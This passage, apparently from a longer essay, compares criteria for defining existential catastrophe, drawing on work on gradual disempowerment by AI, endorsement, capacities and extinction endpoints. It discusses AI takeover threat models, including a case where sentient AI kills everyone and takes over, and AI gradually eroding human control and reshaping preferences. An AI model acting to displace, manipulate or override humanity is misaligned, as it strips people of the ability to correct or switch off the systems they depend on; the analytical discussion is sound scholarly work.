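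The alternative is to use chances that belong to the situation itself. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", which seems to describe the crisis as well as Kennedy's beliefs about it. But a psychologist studying the leaders and a political scientist studying the alliances might assign different chances to the same war. It is unclear which level of description should take priority, so Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities.

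Even with perfect probabilities, the criterion wouldn't be widely acceptable, because it also requires a value for every possible future. A dictator's advisers could assign a high value to centuries of obedience and use the same formula to conclude that the dictator's coup was highly beneficial.

Greaves suggests that people can make such definitions more concrete by replacing some of the evaluative language with a description of the events they think matter most. The resulting definition is more informative but covers fewer cases, and it still depends on the beliefs of whoever chose the description. Criteria based on capacities, endorsement or human agency are likewise more informative but narrower.

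### Capacities and endorsement

One definition Greaves considers is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". If settlers were flourishing on Mars when the Earth became uninhabitable, that life would continue. Unrelated aliens in another galaxy wouldn't count, because they didn't originate on Earth. Someone who also values culture could also require that knowledge and customs continue to pass between generations.

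Those capacities have to survive together. If only mice survived, sentience would continue without science. Bostrom has described the opposite danger, a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared, as a "Disneyland with no children". Nobody has a reliable test for whether machines are conscious, and the people who build them have reasons to misreport whether they are. A company might claim that its machines were conscious when it wanted them to succeed humanity, and deny it when someone proposed giving them rights.

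Mogensen's endorsement account defines a catastrophe as a break with the past that the people affected couldn't have endorsed. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a paper on AI and culture, describes a problem with relying on consent. Culture shapes the preferences people use to judge culture, so if AI gradually changes what they find beautiful or worth protecting, they may never feel that they have lost anything. Suppose that children grow up with AI companions and come to prefer them to human friends. At thirty, nearly all of them approve of this, though their great-grandparents would have been horrified. They would therefore have no reason to oppose the change through elections or consumer boycotts.

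Someone could instead keep the original preferences fixed. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does this for one person who takes advice from an AI. Roughly, its index is

disempowerment = value attainable without the adviser − value expected with the adviser,

where the person's initial preferences determine both values. If she could have achieved 10 alone and can now expect only 7, the index is 3. This captures the position of someone who wants the same things as before but has become less able to get them. The paper leaves changes in her aims for future work.

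Over several generations, it matters a great deal whether an endorsement criterion accounts for changes in values. Abolition was a loss by the values of a slaveholding society, so the criterion has to allow some changes in values. It also has to exclude manufactured approval, though those who manufacture it will claim that they were only persuading people.

### Human agency and gradual disempowerment

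A criterion based on agency is whether people can still influence where civilisation is going and reverse course after a mistake. The most developed account of how they might lose that ability is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that this could happen without any AI seizing power.

Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' need for human labour and thought may matter more, though it is less visible. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. Governments likewise need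 taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

If AI could do nearly all this work better and more cheaply, companies that kept human staff would lose to companies that replaced them. States would face the same pressure from rival states. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and used machines as police would have less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their people. All of this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

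Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income might not protect people, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They suggest that owning capital may not be enough either, and cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. Extinction could follow in the second case, but Kulveit and colleagues regard even the first as an enormous loss of human potential.

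The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the disempowerment scenario includes feedback that worsens the process but none that slows it. Historically, people have resisted technologies, fought over them and changed how societies used them. They also react to what they expect, as when a rumour of failure causes a run on a sound bank. Workers who expect machines to replace them may revolt years before the machines are ready. This is a strong objection to treating disempowerment as the likely result of present trends, but a much weaker one to using it as a criterion, since a society that resists and regains control has kept what the criterion is meant to protect.

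*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence about smaller losses of control by examining disempowerment in people's actual use of language models. It also suggests one link to the larger scenario. If people worked more efficiently with AI than alone, but their work expressed different values, it could crowd out work done without AI. The paper describes the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear as more permanent and pervasive than the disempowerment it studies.

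Agency would probably be acceptable as a criterion to people who disagree about the future. A religious traditionalist and someone who hopes to become posthuman could both want their descendants to be able to correct mistakes. But agency is hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, its share of major company decisions, and the complexity of laws. They admit that researchers don't yet know how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. For example, a prime minister who almost always follows a machine's advice might be fully in charge or not at all, depending on whether she could refuse it.

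### Six cases

The table applies the five criteria to six cases. "Yes" means the case is a catastrophe under that criterion. The answers are based on three assumptions: humanity's future would otherwise have been good; the new species, the uploads and the AI successors are conscious and live as well as humans would have; and the people without influence are comfortable.

| Case | Harm to existing beings | Loss of expected value | Loss of valued capacities | Change people couldn't endorse | Loss of human agency |
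|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, leaving no successors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Homo sapiens* slowly becomes a new species | No | No | No | No, if people could accept the changes | No, if the new species counts as human |
| Everyone chooses to be uploaded | Only if uploading kills | No | No | No | No, if uploads count as human |
| Sentient AI kills everyone and takes over | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
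| Humans live on without influence | No | Depends on how the AI uses the future | No | Yes, unless they freely agreed | Yes, if permanent |
| A small band survives a disaster | Yes | Yes, unless recovery is likely | In part | Yes | No, if they govern themselves |

If terminal extinction were the test, the first four cases would count as catastrophes and the last two would not. None of the five criteria matches this test in all six cases.

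The forced replacement shows the danger of judging only by results. By the expected value and capacities criteria, it isn't a catastrophe, because the killers go on to have excellent lives. Someone who uses either criterion can still condemn the killing, but needs a separate principle to do so.

The criteria of harm and capacities both miss the problem when humans survive without influence. People might raise families, write novels and live to a hundred while machines decide every question about land, energy and law. Anyone who cares only about well-being may see little wrong with this while it lasts, but nobody could do anything if the machines stopped providing food.

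The results are almost reversed for the small band. Fifty people in a valley may run their own affairs without interference, so in a narrow sense they have full agency. But they have lost billions of other people, most of science and nearly every language. The agency criterion handles this case badly unless it covers the power to rebuild as well as freedom from others' control.

If everyone agreed to be uploaded and the uploads couldn't make new bodies, nobody could reverse the decision. But a criterion that forbade every permanent choice would also forbid having children. A more sensible criterion is whether the uploads could still change their laws, their aims and the machines they run on.

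### One threshold, a scale or several endpoints

A single threshold is easy to explain, and officials can write it into a treaty. But it makes events that fall short of it seem less important than they are. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticizes Bostrom's scheme for this.

Measuring human influence on a scale avoids having to choose a threshold for catastrophe. Suppose a country hands one-fortieth of its important decisions over to AI each year, with no right of appeal. If the threshold is the loss of half those decisions, the catastrophe occurs at the end of year 20, though that year was no different from the one before. On a scale where 1 means full human influence and 0 means none, the country declines from the first year, reaching 0.5 after 20 years and 0 after 40.

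Several scores are hard to combine into one. For example, the country might score 0.9 for its economy, 0.6 for its culture and 0.3 for its government, while a neighbour scores 0.55 for each.

| Way of combining the scores | First country | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Lowest score | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Product of the three | 0.162 | 0.166 |

The first country looks better on the average and worse on the other two measures. If influence in one area helps people defend their influence in the others, the average may be too optimistic, but no one knows which measure is right. A government wanting to look good could choose the measure that favoured it. A treaty based on the scale would also still need a threshold score at which countries must act.

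Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint, keep different kinds of loss apart. They define three endpoints:

- Human extinction, in which no living *Homo sapiens* remain.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse, in which humanity permanently loses the capacity to keep or restore a viable civilisation, though people may survive.
- Permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way of regaining it, though people may be numerous and prosperous.

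Sienicki and Sienicki call these criteria a family of endpoints and do not place them on a single scale of damage. A band of survivors in a valley would not be extinct, but its situation would be an irreversible collapse if its descendants could never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency with a number between 0 and 1, but they say that it isn't calibrated and doesn't settle how influence should be shared among people. For example, if one man ruled the world through obedient machines, humans would still be in control in one sense, but nobody else would share that control.

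Reporting the endpoints separately, rather than as a single figure for "existential risk", lets readers apply their own values. Suppose policy A leaves a 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of disempowerment, while policy B leaves 2 per cent and 3 per cent. Someone who thinks comfortable disempowerment is a mild loss may choose A, while someone who thinks it is nearly as bad as extinction will choose B, even if both accept the forecasts.

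Separate figures can also mislead if they are added together, because the endpoints can overlap. If the chances of extinction, collapse and disempowerment are 1, 2 and 5 per cent, the chance of at least one of them could be anywhere from 5 to 8 per cent.

Recovery rates can also mislead. If there is an 8 per cent chance of a worldwide disaster that humanity recovers from and a 2 per cent chance of one that it doesn't, the recovery rate is 80 per cent. If new precautions cut those chances to 2 per cent and 1 per cent, the recovery rate falls to 67 per cent, although the chance of permanent loss has halved. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want analysts to judge precautions by the total risk, which must also include disempowerment that happens without any disaster.

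However long analysts wait, they cannot prove that a collapse or disempowerment is permanent. They have to argue from causes, such as whether people still have the knowledge and materials they would need to recover.

The three endpoints would also miss a genocide that killed tens of millions of people without ending the species, civilisation or humanity's influence over its future. Adding deaths and suffering as a fourth entry would cover such a case, but would make the list longer and harder to use. For most decisions the addition still seems worthwhile, because an analyst would otherwise make the trade-offs where nobody can see them.

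### Extinction as a near-term proxy

There is still a good case for using extinction as the criterion for near-term events, because whether humanity has survived them usually doesn't depend on which definition of humanity is used. An asteroid that killed everyone in 2040 would probably leave no uploads or posthumans, so people could agree that it was a catastrophe without settling what they owed to either.

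Someone who asks about extinction by a near date, such as 2050, can still count everything that survival would make possible in the centuries after it. Mogensen's method is to suppose that humanity survives until the chosen date, and then ask how well the future could be expected to go from there. People also have more control over whether humanity survives the next few decades than over whether it survives the distant future.

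Extinction also meets the other requirements fairly well. People with very different values want to avoid it, and no company could convince the public that eight billion deaths had not happened. What counts as extinction is clear enough, except when small groups survive.

Extinction is least reliable as a proxy for catastrophe in the case of gradual disempowerment, which might happen without a single death. Even if disempowerment did end in extinction, there might be no alarming change in the population until people had already lost the power to respond. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He thought this loss of control would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. This is one researcher's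 estimate, and a very high one. A forecast of extinction is therefore more useful alongside some measure of whether people can still overrule, replace or switch off the systems they depend on.

The proxy also becomes less reliable for more distant dates. A forecaster asked about 2050 can probably count only *Homo sapiens*, but one asked about the year 3000 would first have to decide which descendants to include.
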